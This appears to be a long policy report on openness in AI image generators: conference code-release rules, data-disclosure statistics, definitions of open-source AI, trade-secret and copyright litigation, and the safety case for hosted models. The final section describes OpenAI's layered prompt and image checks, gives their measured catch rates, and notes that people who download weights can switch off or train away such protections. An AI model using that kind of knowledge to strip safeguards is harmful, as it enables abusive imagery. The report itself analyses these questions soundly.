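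NeurIPS (2026) also appeals to accountability in its handbook for authors and reviewers. Under the handbook's code of ethics, researchers who release code or weights should make accessible what others need for "external scrutiny and auditing", and authors should stop using datasets that their creators have withdrawn, except for audits and critical assessment. The second rule can conflict with reproducibility. LAION has replaced the original LAION-5B with a cleaned version, so a researcher who wants to train a new method on exactly the data behind an older model may not be allowed to use them.

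CVPR's 2026 guidelines encourage authors to upload code but don't require it. Authors may train on private data, but they can claim a dataset as a contribution only if they make it available by the deadline for the final version of the paper. The 2025 guidance was more explicit about commercial secrecy and only required authors with proprietary code to say so on the submission form. The CVPR 2027 call for papers doesn't mention releasing code or data.

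For its 2027 conference, ICLR requires a statement on the authors' use of AI and strongly encourages, but doesn't require, a paragraph on reproducibility. It also encourages authors to submit code, though reviewers don't have to read it. Authors sometimes promise code and don't release it, so ECCV, a European computer vision conference, has a rule that authors should release promised code by the deadline for the final version.

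These rules apply only to work that researchers submit to a conference, so a company that posts a technical report online without submitting it doesn't have to fill in a checklist.

### How often researchers release their code

Hicsonmez and colleagues used a language model to examine 55,377 papers that five conferences accepted between 2021 and 2025, and the code repositories the papers link to. They adjusted the model's instructions until its results matched human judgements on a sample of 100 papers, and found that the remaining errors slightly overstated how much was available. The following percentages are calculated from their counts. The other two conferences are ICML, on machine learning, and ICCV, a computer vision conference held every two years.

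| Conference | Training code, previous edition | Training code, 2025 | Weights, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR | 43% | 39% | 26% |
| ICCV | 46% | 35% | 25% |
| ICLR | 49% | 47% | 23% |
| ICML | 41% | 39% | 16% |
| NeurIPS | 47% | 36% | 17% |

The steep fall at NeurIPS may be partly a measurement error. The checklist that authors attach to their papers contains links to the conference's own website. In 2025, the language model classified 5,066 of 5,287 NeurIPS papers as linking to their code, but the researchers' software could copy nothing from 2,067 of those links, up from 858 in 2024. If the model sometimes recorded a conference link instead of the link to a paper's repository, the count missed real code. Across CVPR, ICLR and ICML, the share of papers with training code fell only from 44 to 42 percent between 2024 and 2025.

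Estimates of how many papers release code depend on the method of counting. According to *Paper2Code*, only 19.5 percent of papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS in 2024 came with code, while Hicsonmez and colleagues found training or test code for about half. The lower figure includes only papers with a link in the abstract, and many authors put the link elsewhere.

In every row of the table, training code is more common than weights, the reverse of the pattern among companies that release image generators. Many of the academic papers, however, propose a small change to somebody else's model. *FairImagen* (Fu, Brown and colleagues, 2025), for example, presents a method that reduces gender and racial bias in pictures from Stable Diffusion 3 without retraining it, and comes with the code and the list of 120 professions used in the test prompts. Other researchers can repeat that experiment in full,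 but they can't trace the bias to the images Stable Diffusion 3 learned it from.

Hicsonmez and colleagues also sorted the papers by topic, including image and video synthesis. They report that code release declined for most topics, but show the breakdown only as a chart. They did not count how many papers released training data, in image generation or any other topic.

Because compulsory code release seems unlikely, they propose that conferences ask authors only for the automatic logs of their training runs, the model's outputs and the program that calculated the scores. In a trial with five experienced reviewers, checking a short scoring program took about 5 minutes and a longer one up to an hour. This would catch calculation mistakes and make it harder to invent scores. It wouldn't show whether the method or the data caused an improvement, unless the authors had carried out all four runs.

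### Republishing other people's pictures

The obvious objection to full release is that the pictures belong to other people or show them, and disclosure meant to help these people could leave them worse off. A photographer who resents one company's copying would see the same photograph go to everyone who downloads the dataset. If someone's medical picture had ended up on the web, more people would see it.

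*How Many Images Does It Take?* (2024) studies how many training pictures a generator needs before it can imitate a subject. The research team released its code and described how it had selected the pictures, but withheld both the real and the generated images to balance reproducibility with ethics.

One reply is to publish an index dataset such as LAION-5B, which lists the web addresses of images instead of containing the images. Dead links make an index less useful for reproducibility than for accountability. It also doesn't fully protect people in private photographs, since strangers can still use the addresses to find them.

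Licensed collections are another answer, but not every licence lets a company share the pictures it trains on. Contributors to a stock agency such as Adobe Stock may have agreed to let a company train on their pictures, but that doesn't entitle the company to give the files away. A Creative Commons licence does let anyone redistribute a work, under certain conditions. The CommonCanvas models were trained on about 70 million such pictures in 2023. Even then, the permission comes from the photographer, not the people in the photograph.

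Developers who use openly available collections can also point to them instead of publishing new copies. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a Swiss project whose models interpret text and images, publicly lists every training dataset with its exact version and licence, all of which can be downloaded. The finished models are more restricted, since users must first accept an acceptable use policy.

With controlled access, only approved people see the data. Supervised researchers could retrain a model on the actual pictures, and auditors could look for illegal ones, without the data becoming public. CVPR accepted this arrangement in 2025 even for datasets that authors presented as a contribution, as long as they didn't unreasonably refuse or delay access. The difficulty is deciding who qualifies. Hugging Face thinks that anyone with relevant expertise should, which would include journalists and some of the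 developer's critics. A company that decides who gets access has an obvious reason to exclude them.

An independent body could hold the data instead. Hicsonmez and colleagues imagine authors uploading their code, models and data to a secure server, which would run the experiments and report the results. They consider this too expensive and complicated for the near future, and image generators would be among the most expensive cases.

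## The case for publishing the weights and keeping the data

Many developers let anyone download the weights but keep the dataset private, which is simpler than supervised access. Black Forest Labs, Alibaba and Tencent all release image generators this way. The argument for it is that most people who want to use, change or study a generator need only the weights, while the training images often can't lawfully be shared and few people could afford to train on them again.

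### What researchers can do with the weights

One advantage of a downloaded model is that nobody can take it away. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024), in *Rethinking open source generative AI*, recall that many research teams relied on OpenAI's davinci text models, which OpenAI later retired, putting the reproducibility of a large amount of work at risk. Downloaded weights stay the same for as long as somebody has a copy. (For the same reason, a developer can't recall them from people who misuse them.)

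Adapting a model is also far cheaper than training one. A common method, called LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them:

$$W' = W + BA$$

$W$ is one of the model's weight tables, and $B$ and $A$ are two much thinner tables whose product is the same size as $W$. If $W$ has 3,072 rows and columns, it holds 9.4 million numbers. With a thickness of 16, $B$ and $A$ together hold about 98,000, or 1 percent as many. An illustrator can train this kind of addition on a small set of drawings and share it as a small file.

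People download and adapt published image models on a large scale. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) that after the release of Stable Diffusion, diffusion models went from less than 1 percent of all model downloads on Hugging Face to 20 percent within a year, and communities formed around libraries of added styles.

Researchers with the weights can also record the values the network computes while it makes a picture, change those values to find out what they do, and see which words affect which parts of the picture. To test for bias, they can request a thousand portraits of doctors and count the women. To test for memorisation, they can generate many pictures from one caption, each from different noise. If several come out almost identical, the model has probably stored a training image.

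Finding the cause of a fault is harder than detecting it. Suppose 900 of a thousand generated pictures of doctors show men. The imbalance could come from the training photographs, the captions, a filter that removed more pictures of women, or the later tuning on human ratings, and each would need a different repair. The weights combine the effects of all four. Measuring the filter's effect requires the pictures it removed, which never directly influenced the weights.

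Outsiders also can't rule out that test images were in the training set. They might find a few that the model memorised, but finding none doesn't prove that the training set contained none. *Instella* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same limits for language models released without their data. Researchers can't fully reproduce the results, check for this kind of contamination or study the effects of data choices.

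### Reasons for keeping the data

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, defends withholding some training data in detail in *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, a set of answers to common questions. It argues that laws that permit training on a work often restrict sharing it. All Things Open explains that EU exceptions for text and data mining, for example, allow training on copyrighted material but not redistributing it. Privacy law adds other limits, and the public domain differs from country to country, so a dataset that is safe to share in one place may not be in another. If open developers had to publish everything they trained on, they could use only fully open data, while their closed competitors could use much more.

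The Initiative also argues that developers who name their sources invite complaints that secretive ones avoid. In *Explaining the concept of Data information*, it suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic probably trained on the same questionable material as the creators of two public text datasets, The Pile and Dolma, but that this is much harder to prove. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse agree that disclosure can create legal exposure but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that many developers withhold information about their data precisely to evade scientific, legal and regulatory scrutiny.

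The legal argument against distributing copies of photographs is strong. It is weaker against publishing their URLs, as LAION did, and weaker still against naming the collections they came from.

Another argument for withholding the data is that few researchers could afford to retrain a model on it. Even Z-Image's $630,000 training run is beyond the budget of most university groups. But researchers could also search the data or use it to test a filter on a small model, which would cost far less.

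Neither argument explains why these developers also withhold their training code, which contains nobody's photographs and costs nothing to read. Developers may have commercial reasons to keep it secret, but they need to defend those separately.

### The dispute over the term "open source"

Software is open source if anyone can get the source code and may use, study, modify and share the software. Image generators have no exact equivalent of source code, so developers and their critics disagree about what an open-source model must include. The answer has legal consequences, because the EU AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, though not from the duty to publish a summary of training content.

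The Open Source Initiative published its definition of open source AI on 28 October 2024. The definition requires developers to release the weights and the "complete source code used to train and run the system", according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* (2025). That includes the code for processing and filtering the data (BigDATAwire, 2024). Developers must give "sufficiently detailed information" in place of the full dataset, so that "a skilled person" can "build a substantially equivalent system".

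The Initiative divides training data into four classes and sets a requirement for each. The last column gives illustrative examples for image generators.

| Class of data | What the developer must provide | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Open: anyone may copy and reshare it | The data | Photographs under a Creative Commons licence |
| Public: anyone can inspect it while it stays online | Full details of where to get it | Photographs on ordinary web pages |
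| Obtainable: others can get it, perhaps for a fee | Full details of where to get it | Pictures from a stock agency |
| Unshareable: the developer can't share it, for reasons it can explain | A detailed description of the data and how the developer collected it | Medical scans, users' private photographs |

Under the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI, a developer who trained on pictures from the web would have to publish something close to an index dataset like LAION-5B. BigDATAwire and others summarise the definition as not requiring developers to release training data, but the Initiative says this exemption covers only data that the developer can't legally share.

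Techzine's *Open-source definition of AI is here, but data remains point of discussion* reports that some critics want all of the training data, because they think a model without it isn't fully reproducible and is less transparent and secure. The Initiative replies that training data isn't equivalent to source code, because people who modify a trained model don't necessarily start from its data. The volunteers who helped draft the definition judged the code for training and data processing to be more important for modifying a model.

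This reply is convincing about modification, as the popularity of LoRA suggests. It is less convincing about study, another of the four freedoms, and the Initiative itself calls training data important for studying modern systems. Much of the dispute is about which freedom should decide the matter.

Another difficulty is that nobody has settled how much detail is enough. In *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, a thread on the Initiative's forum, one participant defended an earlier draft as "vague on purpose", so that it would survive changes in technology. The Initiative also doesn't rule on individual models, since it reviews only legal documents. Open Future, in *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness*, supports the definition but argues that somebody must check the systems as well as their licences. Volunteers did test some models against the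 definition during the drafting. Five passed, including OLMo and T5, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed. None of the models the Initiative names is an image generator.

Journalists and companies use the term "open source" much more loosely. Open Source For You's *Alibaba Launches Open Source Qwen-Image-2512 As A Serious Alternative* calls the model "fully open source" because its licence allows free use and modification. VentureBeat's *Qwen-Image is a powerful, open source new AI image generator* uses the term for an earlier version, but also describes the training data as "a tightly guarded secret". Liesenfeld and Dingemanse call it open-washing when companies take credit for openness while withholding critical information about how they trained their models.

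### Grades instead of a single label

Some researchers prefer to grade releases. White, Haddad and colleagues (2024), in *The Model Openness Framework*, separate two questions that the word "open" tends to blur. Completeness is about which parts a developer publishes, and openness is about whether the licences let people use those parts freely. The framework covers 17 components and has three classes:

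- **Class III, Open Model:** the architecture, final weights, a technical report, test results, and cards describing the model and the data.
- **Class II, Open Tooling:** all of that, plus the code for training, running and testing the model, and the test data.
- **Class I, Open Science:** all of that, plus the training datasets, the code that prepared them, a research paper and weights saved during training.

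The Open Source Initiative's definition falls between the top two classes, since it requires the data-processing code but not all of the data. Licences matter in every class. White and colleagues don't count the language model BLOOM as open, although its developers documented it thoroughly, because its licence restricts what people may do with it.

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse grade 14 features of a release separately, giving 1 point for open, half a point for partial and none for closed. Their 2024 survey covered 40 text generators and six image generators, and Stable Diffusion was the most open of the six. They say its open training data made audits possible, including some that found deeply problematic content.

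Later versions of Stable Diffusion have been less open. The two researchers now run a larger database, the European Open Source AI Index, which currently has 12 criteria. Its *Stable Diffusion* entry covers version 3.5 Large, from October 2024. It records no training code, unclear wording about the data, and weights that people can download only after giving contact details and accepting the company's own licence. The index's *FLUX* entry, on FLUX.2 [dev], lists a blog post but no technical paper. Mixing data sources isn't new. According to the index's *DeepFloyd* entry, the developers of that 2023 generator used LAION data together with internal datasets.

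A total score can hide what a developer withholds. If all criteria count equally, a model whose developer withholds all the data and the training code but is open about everything else could still earn about 6.5 of the 12 points, partly because the index counts the weights twice, once for the base model and once for the finished one. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse acknowledge this kind of problem and suggest making the criteria that matter for the purpose at hand count for more.

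The next table applies the Initiative's definition and the framework to four current image generators. The verdicts are estimates based on what the developers have published.

| Model | Initiative's definition | Model Openness Framework |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 [dev] | Fails: non-commercial licence, no training code, no named sources | No class, because of the licence |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 | Fails: licence excludes some countries, no training code, no named sources | No class, because of the licence |
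| Qwen-Image | Fails: no training code, no named sources | Perhaps Class III, if its breakdown by subject counts as a data card |
| LLaDA-Image | Probably passes, if its licences are free enough | Perhaps Class I, on the same condition and if it includes weights saved during training |

### Disclosure among models on Hugging Face

Longpre and colleagues measured how disclosure has changed among downloadable models of all kinds. They used Hugging Face's download records from June 2020 to August 2025 and excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads, which left 851,000 models and 97.6 percent of all downloads. For details missing from the automatic records, they used the 200 most downloaded models of each week, a total of 2,875 models that account for about half of all downloads.

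Trained annotators read the model cards and papers and chose one of four labels for the training data. "Disclosed: available" meant that all the main datasets were named and public. "Disclosed: unavailable" meant a detailed list of proprietary sources, "partially disclosed" meant only general information, such as "web data", and "not disclosed" meant no information. The percentages below are shares of downloads, so popular models count for more. The last row is calculated from the others.

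| Training data | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed and available | 79.3% | 58.5% | 53.5% | 39.8% |
| Disclosed but unavailable | 2.1% | 1.2% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Not disclosed | 9.8% | 23.4% | 31.6% | 43.1% |
| Remainder, presumably partially disclosed | 8.8% | 16.9% | 12.7% | 14.2% |

Longpre and colleagues conclude that downloads of open-weight models overtook those of "truly open source" models for the first time in 2025. However, the annotators' questions did not cover training code, so some models counted as "truly open source" may not meet the Initiative's definition.

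A coding rule also exaggerates the decline somewhat. For a model derived from another, the annotators considered only the data used in the adaptation, and chose "not disclosed" if the developer mentioned none. This rule applied to quantised models, which are copies compressed to run on cheaper hardware, often without further training. Their share of downloads grew from zero to 12.2 percent. But even if all of them were labelled "not disclosed", leaving them out would raise the 2025 figure for available data only from 39.8 to about 45 percent.

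The study gives no separate figure for image generators, and its overall trend can't be used to infer one. Diffusion models made up only 0.1 percent of downloads up to 2022, when most people were downloading text models such as Google's BERT, so the 79.3 percent is almost no evidence of how open image developers used to be. By 2025, image generators accounted for 23 percent of downloads. The data the team released on Hugging Face records both the disclosure label and the type of output, so other researchers could calculate the figure for image generators.

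## The commercial and legal case for secrecy

Developers rarely explain at length why they withhold training data or code. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, a language model, omits the model's size and dataset construction, and gives competition and safety as the reasons in a single sentence. *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2025) observes that companies often call such information proprietary or say that sharing it would weaken their market position. These short statements reflect worries that competitors might copy expensive work, suppliers might object, documenting billions of pictures might cost too much, and copyright owners might sue.

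### What competitors could copy

A developer can't be sure that a choice of data is good until it has trained a model on it. Suppose a company tries 40 mixtures of sources on small models, at a hypothetical $20,000 a run. It spends $800,000 to find the best mixture, while a competitor who reads the result in a technical report can check it for $20,000 or adopt it for nothing. Failed experiments are worth hiding too. The MOSS-Image developers found that a plausible set of filters ruined their test model's ability to write legible text, and by publishing this they saved their rivals from the same mistake. A company that expects to give away its findings has less reason to pay for the experiments. Patents would help little, because the owner of a patented captioning method couldn't tell whether a secretive rival was using it.

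Fear of imitation is a good reason to hide filters, captioning methods and data mixtures, but it doesn't explain the choices in Alibaba's report on Qwen-Image well. The report describes the filtering and captioning, which are expensive to work out, but not the sources of the images, which any competitor could guess at for free. A company that mainly feared imitation would be more likely to do the reverse. Alibaba may still be guarding the exact mixture, but its decision not to name any source probably has more to do with the law.

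Zuzanna Warso and Paul Keller of Open Future, a European think tank, doubt that there is much to protect. In *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), they argue that the big developers all train on more or less the same publicly available material. The EU's template for public summaries of training data asks for the top 10 percent of crawled domain names, and they expect every developer's list to be nearly identical. They offer no measurements, and their examples are general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Image companies' data differs more, since Adobe has its own picture agency and Midjourney has its users' ratings, but the argument is plausible for pictures from ordinary web pages.

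### What counts as a trade secret

US and EU law have similar tests for a trade secret. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. The information must also have economic value because other people who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily discover it by proper means. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive, also from 2016, requires secrecy, commercial value due to that secrecy, and reasonable steps to preserve it.

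Under the directive, information can also be secret "in the precise configuration and assembly of its components", and the US act covers compilations. A mixture of training data can therefore qualify as a trade secret even if every source in it is public.

The following table applies these tests to what a developer of an image generator might know. The verdicts are estimates and assume that the developer has guarded the information.

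| Information | Value to a competitor | Trade secret? |
|---|---|---|
| Names of public datasets used | Low, since specialists know the candidates | Seldom |
| Most-crawled domain names | Low, since the large sites are obvious | Seldom |
| Full list of domain names | Higher if it reveals a rich but obscure source | Perhaps |
| Total number of images | Low | Doubtful |
| Names of licensed suppliers | Moderate, since a rival could approach them | Perhaps |
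| Prices paid to suppliers | High in negotiations | Probably |
| Filter thresholds and captioning instructions | High | Probably |
| Training code | High | Probably |
| Exact share of each source at each stage of training | High | The clearest case |

The items that artists and photographers most want to see are mostly near the top of the table, where the case for secrecy is weak. An index of every picture used is harder to classify, because it would show photographers whether their work was included but would also let a competitor reconstruct much of the training mixture.

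Some developers may value a secret source list only because it keeps potential claimants from learning which works the developers used. This motive fits the US definition of a trade secret poorly, since courts usually look for an advantage over competitors. The preamble to the EU directive is broader and mentions harm to the owner's financial interests.

The law can sometimes require a company to disclose even a genuine trade secret. The directive leaves in force any law that requires disclosure in the public interest. In the US, xAI has challenged California's disclosure law, partly on the ground that it takes the company's trade secrets. But a company can withhold information that isn't a trade secret if nobody has a legal right to it.

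### Contracts with suppliers

A developer that has promised to keep the terms of a deal confidential can't publish them, even if they don't qualify as trade secrets. If it did, it could have to pay damages and could lose the supplier. The supplier may also want secrecy because it charges two customers very different prices for the same archive, or because it fears protests from photographers who didn't expect their work to train an image generator.

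Midjourney relies on such promises in its European filing, but they cover only material it bought or licensed. The form also has a space for large public datasets, which come with no such contract. Midjourney filled that space with a general remark about data accessible online.

Suppliers do not always insist on secrecy. Getty Images, a large picture agency, announced a multi-year agreement with the search company Perplexity in October 2025. EVOX Productions' *Complaint for Copyright Infringement* (2026) cites the agreement as proof that AI companies can obtain licences. It covers displaying pictures, and a supplier may be more reluctant to disclose a training deal, but it shows that the parties can announce a deal without revealing the price. Developers also help to write these contracts, so they can ask for permission to name the supplier. Confidentiality clauses usually allow disclosures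 that the law requires.

### The cost of documentation

LAION-5B has 5.85 billion entries. At five seconds per entry, working out who owned each picture would take about 4,500 working years. David Holz, the founder of Midjourney, said in a September 2022 *Forbes* interview that anyone who gathers a hundred million pictures can't realistically trace the source of each one. EVOX Productions' *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement* (2026) quotes the interview.

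Finding the owner of a picture is hard. EVOX, a Californian company that photographs cars and licenses the pictures to dealers and car websites, found 103,957 of its photographs in the English part of LAION-5B. All of them were on other companies' websites, so a list of domain names alone would not have identified EVOX as the owner.

Recording a picture's address is much easier than identifying its owner, because the software that downloads the picture needs the address anyway. LAION published billions of addresses without knowing who owned the pictures. EVOX then identified its own pictures, because many of the addresses contained the company's name or its file names, which it could match to its copyright registrations. Publishing addresses therefore moves most of the work of identification to owners, who know their own pictures. A new project can save the addresses from the start, but a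 developer that threw them away years ago would find them expensive to recover.

### How claimants used Stability AI's openness

Developers argue that training on copyrighted pictures is fair use because the model learns general patterns from them. Copyright owners argue that companies copied their work without permission to build products that compete with it. Even a developer that expects to win may want to avoid a lawsuit, which can last for years and cost a great deal. Bommasani and colleagues found in 2023 that none of the ten companies they scored earned a point for disclosing who created its data or the data's copyright and licence status. They noted that these issues were the subject of ongoing lawsuits. The lack of disclosure is consistent with a fear of legal claims, although this information is also among the hardest to collect.

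Stability AI is the best test of the legal case for secrecy because it disclosed that its early models were trained on a public dataset from LAION. In January 2023, the illustrator Sarah Andersen and two other artists sued Stability, Midjourney and DeviantArt, an online art community with a generator based on Stable Diffusion. Andersen had searched LAION's datasets for her work on haveibeentrained.com. The companies objected that she hadn't identified which registered works they had used. In October 2023, according to the law firm Perkins Coie, the court decided that her searches made the claim plausible enough to proceed. National Law Review's *AI Copyright Infringement Suit Proceeds in California District Court* calls this significant because claimants often can't tell which of their works a developer used.

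The same ruling offers some support for secrecy. Only the claim against Stability over its training images survived. *Federal Judge Dismissive of AI Complaint*, by another law firm, MSK, explains that the claims against Midjourney and DeviantArt failed because the artists had not alleged specific facts about either company's part in scraping and using Andersen's works. Secrecy can't be the whole explanation, since DeviantArt said openly that it used Stable Diffusion. The advantage was also temporary, because the artists rewrote their complaint and added the video company Runway, which had helped to develop Stable Diffusion, and in August 2024 the judge let copyright claims against all four companies go ahead.

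The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motions to Dismiss* (2024) shows how much of the artists' rewritten case rested on published names. The artists proposed to represent every American owner of a registered copyright in a LAION-5B picture used to train the companies' products, a similar group for LAION-400M, and a group of artists on a list of names that, they alleged, Midjourney had disclosed. Their case was also helped by a quotation unrelated to documentation, in which Stability's chief executive said that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could recreate any of them. The court will hear arguments for deciding the case without a trial on 17 February 2027, according to *Sarah Andersen's copyright lawsuit, the 1st filed v. AI companies* (2026), a post on Chat GPT Is Eating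 the World, a blog that tracks AI copyright suits.

Getty sued Stability in London and the United States in early 2023. Its first American complaint alleged that Stability had followed links in LAION's dataset to pages on Getty's websites. Getty Images' *Complaint* (2025), which restarted the American case in California, alleges that Stability copied more than 12 million photographs. Getty also had evidence that didn't depend on the dataset, because Stable Diffusion sometimes produced pictures with a distorted Getty watermark.

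In April 2026, the Californian judge let most of the case proceed, as Bloomberg Law's *Getty's AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability's Bid for Dismissal* (2026) reports. She dismissed one claim, about false copyright information. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Getty Images mostly wins surviving motion to dismiss claims* (2026) quotes her reasoning that Getty had treated the watermarks as an accident of training and hadn't alleged the necessary intent. The trial is due to start in January 2028, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Thompson sets scheduling order in Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025).

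LAION's published dataset was only partly useful to Getty in its London case against Stability. To win on training, Getty had to prove that Stability had copied the pictures in the United Kingdom, and the dataset didn't show where the copying took place. The law firm Milbank's *A win for AI developers?* explains that Getty's case didn't materially improve after Stability handed over documents, and that Stability's witnesses denied that the downloads had taken place in the country. Getty dropped the claim during the trial, which ran from 9 to 30 June 2025 according to CMS's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2026). That November, the judge rejected Getty's remaining copyright argument, that the model itself was an infringing copy, but found some limited trade mark infringement.

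Stability's papers became less specific about training data after the first lawsuits. The company had named LAION as a source for the versions of Stable Diffusion that it released in 2022. Its July 2023 paper on Stable Diffusion XL refers only to an "internal dataset", although it criticises competitors for their opacity. The 2024 paper on Stable Diffusion 3 describes the filters and the mixture of original and synthetic captions, but not the sources of the images used to train the final model. For version 3.5, Stability mentions only synthetic data and "filtered publicly available data".

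The timing suggests that the lawsuits were part of why Stability disclosed less, but the company hasn't confirmed this, and it was also becoming more commercial. Disclosing less didn't prevent legal claims over the later model, Stable Diffusion XL. The Andersen claimants allege that Stability trained it on LAION-5B too.

### The EVOX suit

EVOX's suit of 2 July 2026 against Stability, Runway, DeviantArt and Hugging Face shows how precise a claim based on a published dataset can be. The complaint lists all 103,957 photographs by title and registration number. US law normally allows damages of at least $750 for each infringed work registered in time. If a court found infringement and counted every photograph separately, the minimum would be about $78 million.

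EVOX also uses LAION's documentation against the developers. LAION added watermark scores to help users of the dataset, and EVOX argues that the developers could have used those scores to leave out marked photographs and chose not to.

EVOX is suing Hugging Face because it distributed Stable Diffusion and hosts Stanford Cars, a research dataset of 8,144 pictures that allegedly includes 225 of EVOX's. Unlike LAION's index, Stanford Cars contains the image files, and EVOX believes that people have downloaded it from Hugging Face at least 90,000 times. Hugging Face didn't answer the complaint, so the court's clerk entered a default against it, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *EVOX Productions secures default in copyright suit v. Hugging Face* (2026). A default is not yet a judgment, and the court can set it aside for good cause.

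EVOX had already sued Stanford University over ImageNet, an influential collection of labelled pictures that Stanford researchers helped compile. The case survived a motion to dismiss, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Stanford University sued for copyright infringement* (2026). These claims concern the distribution of the pictures themselves, so they support a narrower worry than the one about naming sources. A developer that published only the pictures' web addresses would avoid that claim.

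On 12 October 2026, Stability, Runway and DeviantArt each asked the court to dismiss EVOX's claims. *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026), from PayAuthors, a site that follows AI copyright cases, summarises the three motions. Stability argues that training was fair use and that its model's outputs share only a photographic "look" with EVOX's pictures, such as white backgrounds and a certain camera height. Runway and DeviantArt add that they didn't train the model.

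Stability also argues that EVOX sued too late, and its past openness supports that argument. American copyright owners have three years to sue, which many courts count from when the owner discovered the copying or should have discovered it. Stability points out that Stable Diffusion and the LAION datasets were public by October 2022, almost four years before the suit. EVOX says in its complaint that it couldn't reasonably have found out before July 2023, because the copying and training took place inside the companies' own systems. If the court accepts Stability's argument, publishing a dataset will have limited how long the dataset's users can be sued, while a developer that hides its sources may face suits for much longer. The hearing is set for 11 January 2027.

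### Midjourney as a counter-example

Midjourney names no dataset in either of its official filings on training data, but copyright owners have sued it anyway, including Disney and Universal in June 2025. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, describes the studios' complaint as 110 pages long and mostly made up of example pictures. One is Midjourney's output for the prompt "Sulley, animated", which recognisably shows Sulley from the film *Monsters, Inc.* The studios could make their claim without knowing which dataset the character came from. A court order of September 2026 now requires Midjourney to give their lawyers a complete copy of the data, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026).

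Midjourney has, however, disclosed some information about its training data. In the 2022 interview, Holz called the data "just a big scrape of the Internet" and said that the company used published open datasets. In a court document dated 13 March 2026 in the Andersen case, Midjourney admitted that it had trained one or more of its models on pictures from web addresses listed in LAION-400M, LAION-5B and a DataComp dataset, another large public index. Its European filing, dated four days later, mentions none of these datasets. Both documents may be accurate, because the filing covers only the V8 models and the admissions don't specify all the versions concerned. EVOX quoted both the interview and the admissions when it sued Midjourney on 30 July 2026.

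The studios' case shows that hiding its sources doesn't protect a developer from lawsuits, at least if its product draws famous characters. Secrecy may still prevent other suits. Midjourney's reported revenue of about $500 million in 2025 makes it a tempting target whatever it publishes, and nobody can count the suits that never began because a photographer found no evidence. EVOX compares Midjourney's pictures with its own, but they share features such as the camera angle and the shadow under the car, which Stability dismisses as merely a look in the other case. EVOX needed LAION's index to count its photographs. Secrecy therefore gives a developer little protection against Disney, but more against photographers and illustrators whose work is harder to recognise in a generated picture.

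## The safety case for withholding models and code

The safety argument for withholding a model is that people can use an image generator to harass, deceive and abuse others, and a developer can do more to stop them if the model stays on its own servers. OpenAI and Google both made similar arguments in 2022, months before artists and Getty sued Stability AI. Fear of such lawsuits mainly gives developers a reason to hide their data rather than the model.

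### The reasons OpenAI and Google gave in 2022

*Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022), the DALL-E 2 paper, lists deceptive and otherwise harmful images among the model's risks. It argues that these risks depend on how the developer deploys the model and who has access to it. OpenAI also worried that an unfiltered model might produce sexual or violent images, even for innocent requests.

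OpenAI therefore opened DALL-E 2 in stages. It first invited 23 outside researchers to look for flaws, and they recommended starting with trusted users only. About 400 people had access at first, according to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022). OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022) reported that users had made over 3 million images by 18 May and that the company was ready to admit up to 1,000 more people a week. A public beta followed in July.

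Google was more cautious with Imagen and released neither the code nor a public demonstration. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, by Saharia, Chan and colleagues, cites harassment, misinformation and social bias as reasons. The developers' early tests suggested that Imagen was biased towards drawing people with lighter skin and followed Western gender stereotypes when it drew people at work. They were also concerned about the training data, because outside researchers had found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes in LAION-400M, which supplied nearly half of Imagen's image-text pairs.

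Those researchers could examine LAION-400M because it was public. Nobody outside Google could examine the other 460 million or so pairs, which came from internal datasets. Saharia and colleagues say the findings show the value of dataset audits and thorough documentation, so their paper supports disclosing data even though it defends withholding a model.

Both companies have since opened their image generators to the public, OpenAI through ChatGPT and Google through its Nano Banana models, but they still withhold the weights and training code. The risk of misuse may still be a reason to withhold them, but the risk of bias is a poor one, because a popular online service can spread stereotyped pictures as widely as a downloadable model can, and outsiders can study the bias more thoroughly if they have the weights.

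### What a hosted service can control

When a company hosts a model, every request passes through its computers, so it can refuse a prompt, inspect an uploaded photograph, block a finished picture, suspend a user and fix a weakness for everyone at once. If it releases the weights, people who download them can switch off any checks that come with them, and the company can't see what they make or take the model back.

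ChatGPT Images 2.5 is an example of hosted control. An AI model first reads each request and refuses those that break OpenAI's rules. A second model, trained to reason about the rules, checks the text and any uploaded pictures that reach the generator, then checks the finished picture before the user sees it.

In its April 2026 tests of ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI measured how many violations such checks catch. It generated 3,112 pictures from prompts designed to provoke violations, and an automated grader judged that 685, or 22 percent, broke the rules. The image check caught 598 of these. The prompt check caught 529, including 60 that the image check had missed. Both checks missed the remaining 27, or 0.9 percent of all the pictures generated.

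The drop from 22 to 0.9 percent is a rough estimate of what a user could undo by running the same model without the checks. Training can also build some protection into the model itself. OpenAI trained one mode, which reasons before drawing, to turn forbidden requests into harmless pictures, and only 6.7 percent of that mode's pictures broke the rules before any checks. A downloaded copy would keep this protection until someone removed it with further training.

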